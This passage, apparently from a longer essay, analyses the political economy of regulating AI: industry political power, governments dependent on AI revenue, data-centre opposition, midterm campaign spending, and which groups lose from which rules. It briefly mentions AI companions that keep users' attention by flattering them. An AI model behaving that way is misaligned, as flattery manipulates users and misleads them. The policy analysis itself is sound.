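- **Money:** how much it can spend on politics.
- **Coverage:** whether its voters live where the electoral system makes them count.

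Australia's gambling clubs had all four, including members in marginal seats. A company can be enormously valuable and still lack most of them.

Suppose a product's harm becomes clear once 50 million people use it, and its makers become too strong to regulate once 100 million do. Policymakers can act between those two points. If the numbers are reversed, the makers are already too strong to regulate when the harm becomes clear. Slower growth gives policymakers more time in the first case, but it does not create a chance to act in the second, because both thresholds depend on the size of the industry.

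Callander therefore looks for ways to stop economic success from turning into political power. Congress could give an independent agency clear authority over AI before the industry is strong enough to prevent it. The industry might later capture the agency but would struggle to abolish it, because a minority in the Senate can block most bills. Governments could also keep the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts with the most jobs and public sympathy. Norway did something similar when it gave charities income that no longer depended on slot machines.

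Callander also expects politics to lock in particular technologies. The first successful companies can lobby for technical standards that suit their own products, which gives later companies a reason to copy them. If the first popular companions hold users' attention by flattering them, both the standards and the market might favour flattering companions over blunter ones.

The chapter presents an argument but no measurements. Its main example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. Callander explains how growth gives an industry more power, but says much less about how growth creates opposition. This gap matters for AI because a data centre that supports jobs in one town may raise electricity bills in a neighbouring town.

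### Governments that live on AI

Two broader theories suggest that reliance on AI could weaken voters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which Barnett drew on, argues that ordinary competition would be enough to make people lose their influence, even if no AI system seized power. For instance, a company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI no longer has to worry about a strike.

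*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that some governments that live on oil revenue neglect their people, partly because they do not need to tax them, and that a government that got most of its money from AI could do the same. Such a government would rely on AI revenue as the treasuries came to rely on gambling machines, except that AI revenue could replace nearly all other taxes.

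The intelligence curse is a different danger from a constituency of users. Politicians who give in to pensioners do so because they need pensioners' votes. Under the intelligence curse, a government would protect AI even if most voters wanted it restricted, because it would depend more on the industry than on voters.

The American government is a long way from that point. In recent years it has raised more than four fifths of its revenue from taxes on individuals' incomes and wages. Replacing many workers would reduce this revenue, so a government might try to slow the change well before AI companies paid enough tax to make up the difference. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios assume technological progress will continue without interruption. A political backlash could interrupt it.

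### How much already depends on AI

Investors have the most obvious stake. Anthropic alone was worth $965 billion in June 2026, shortly after it filed to go public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A rule that reduced that value by a tenth would cost investors nearly $100 billion. A public listing would also expose pension funds and ordinary savers to such losses, some of whom may never have used a chatbot.

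Amodei has called AI's earning potential a trap. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year", and that this made it very difficult to restrain. His own company is only a partial exception, since it proposed a slowdown while preparing to sell its shares.

Investors would not always lose from a slowdown. If the leading AI companies all trained new models less often, they would save a lot of money and might find it easier to stay ahead of smaller rivals, though their chip suppliers would lose orders. President Trump has claimed that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while his administration accuses them of seeking an exemption to protect their position. Both could be true of different rules, so investors would have reason to oppose some rules and support others.

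The wider economy has come to depend on the AI construction boom. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. That figure overstates the effect of AI, because much of the equipment was imported and some of the money and electricity would otherwise have gone to other uses. Even so, a president who fears a recession would hesitate to stop the construction.

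Businesses that use AI are a less certain source of support. In late 2025, fewer than one in five American firms told the Census Bureau that they used it. Use has presumably grown since then, but a firm does not necessarily need any particular model. Suppose a firm saves $600,000 a year by using AI to handle customers' questions, and switching to another model takes 500 hours of rewriting instructions and checking answers, at $100 an hour. Losing its present model would cost the firm $50,000 once, about a month's savings, while losing every such model would cost it $600,000 a year.

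That firm has little reason to fight the withdrawal of one faulty model if it gets enough notice to test a replacement. Subscribers who used GPT-4o for work eventually got such notice. Switching would cost more for firms that have trained a model on their own records or need regulators to approve any change.

Data centres also provide jobs, but most of them end when construction does. Electricians and pipefitters therefore have more of a stake in new data centres than in finished ones, and building unions have often supported new projects. These workers are well organised and live in many states, so they give the industry some of the numbers and geographic spread it otherwise lacks. But they care about how much the companies build, which a rule against sycophancy would hardly affect.

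### Bills, land and lost work

The same data centres have also created opposition. In 2025, the independent monitor for PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, reported that data centres in the area had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough power for one year. That is roughly $140 for each of the 67 million people in the area, although businesses pay part of it. Most of those people get no direct benefit from the data centres, and many can see the cost on their bills.

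Higher electricity bills can decide an election. In November 2025 two Democrats won seats on the commission that regulates electricity in Georgia, each with about 60 percent of the vote, in a state where their party rarely wins such offices. They campaigned on electricity prices, and data centres were part of the argument. The commission's earlier rate increases had other causes too, so voters were only partly reacting to AI.

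Local opponents have often acted before a project gets that far. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents helped block or delay in the second quarter of 2025. Residents object to noise, water use and the loss of farmland as well as bills. It helps them that a town council can refuse planning permission without taking a view on whether AI is safe. But a company whose project is blocked may build elsewhere.

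People who lose work to AI have a stronger grievance, but they may be harder to organise. An employer can blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, or replace workers gradually by not hiring new ones. Someone who never gets an interview cannot easily tell whether AI was the reason. In Pierson's terms, a missing job offer is neither visible nor easy to trace, unlike a higher electricity bill.

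### Money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors tried to build political power directly. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded mainly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. It wanted a single set of light national rules to replace state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

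Those two sums show a large financial advantage for the side that wanted fewer rules. But the money did not make up for a weak message in the November 2026 midterm elections, when the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well.

The result is still limited evidence of what voters think about AI, because they had many other reasons for their choices. A campaign group's record also depends on which races it enters, and a group that supports likely winners will look more powerful than it is. But legislators pay attention to such records, and those who want to regulate AI now have less reason to fear the industry's money than they did after the cryptocurrency companies' success in 2024.

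Anthropic's donation also divided the industry, putting one of the largest AI companies on the opposite side from OpenAI's president. This is close to what Callander hoped for, with companies competing politically as well as commercially. The division may not last, because Anthropic and OpenAI could disagree about national safety standards and still join forces against a rule that made both liable for every conversation with a distressed user.

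### Who would lose from which rule

Economic reliance on AI has so far probably created more opponents than defenders among voters, but the defenders have much more money. The opponents include people who pay higher bills or live near a proposed data centre. Many people who benefit from AI, such as savers with a small stake in an AI company, may not know it. The balance between the two groups could shift as more businesses build their work around AI.

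What each group could lose also depends on the rule. A rule that requires companies to correct a misaligned product affects very different people from one that halts the development of new models.

| Group | Correcting one product | Halting development of new models |
|---|---|---|
| Users attached to a companion | Could lose the companion they know | Could keep it, and fewer new models would replace it |
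| Other subscribers | Little, if they can switch | Future improvements |
| Businesses using AI | A one-off cost of testing a replacement | Future savings, but not present ones |
| Data centre builders | Almost nothing | Much of their future work |
| Investors | Little, unless the product earns much of the company's income | Potentially very large sums |

The strongest economic interests are therefore a serious obstacle to a halt, but they have little reason to resist a narrow correction to a companion. They might resist a rule broad enough to threaten a company's main product. Some users treat ChatGPT as a companion and many businesses use it as a tool, so a rule that forced OpenAI to withdraw it entirely would unite these groups in opposition, while a change to its manner would not.

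Investors and users who are attached to their companions might disagree about safety rules. Investors want regular releases of new models, and each release gives companies a reason to retire an older one. A user whose companion exists only in the current model may therefore see the next release as a bigger threat than a regulator who blocks it.
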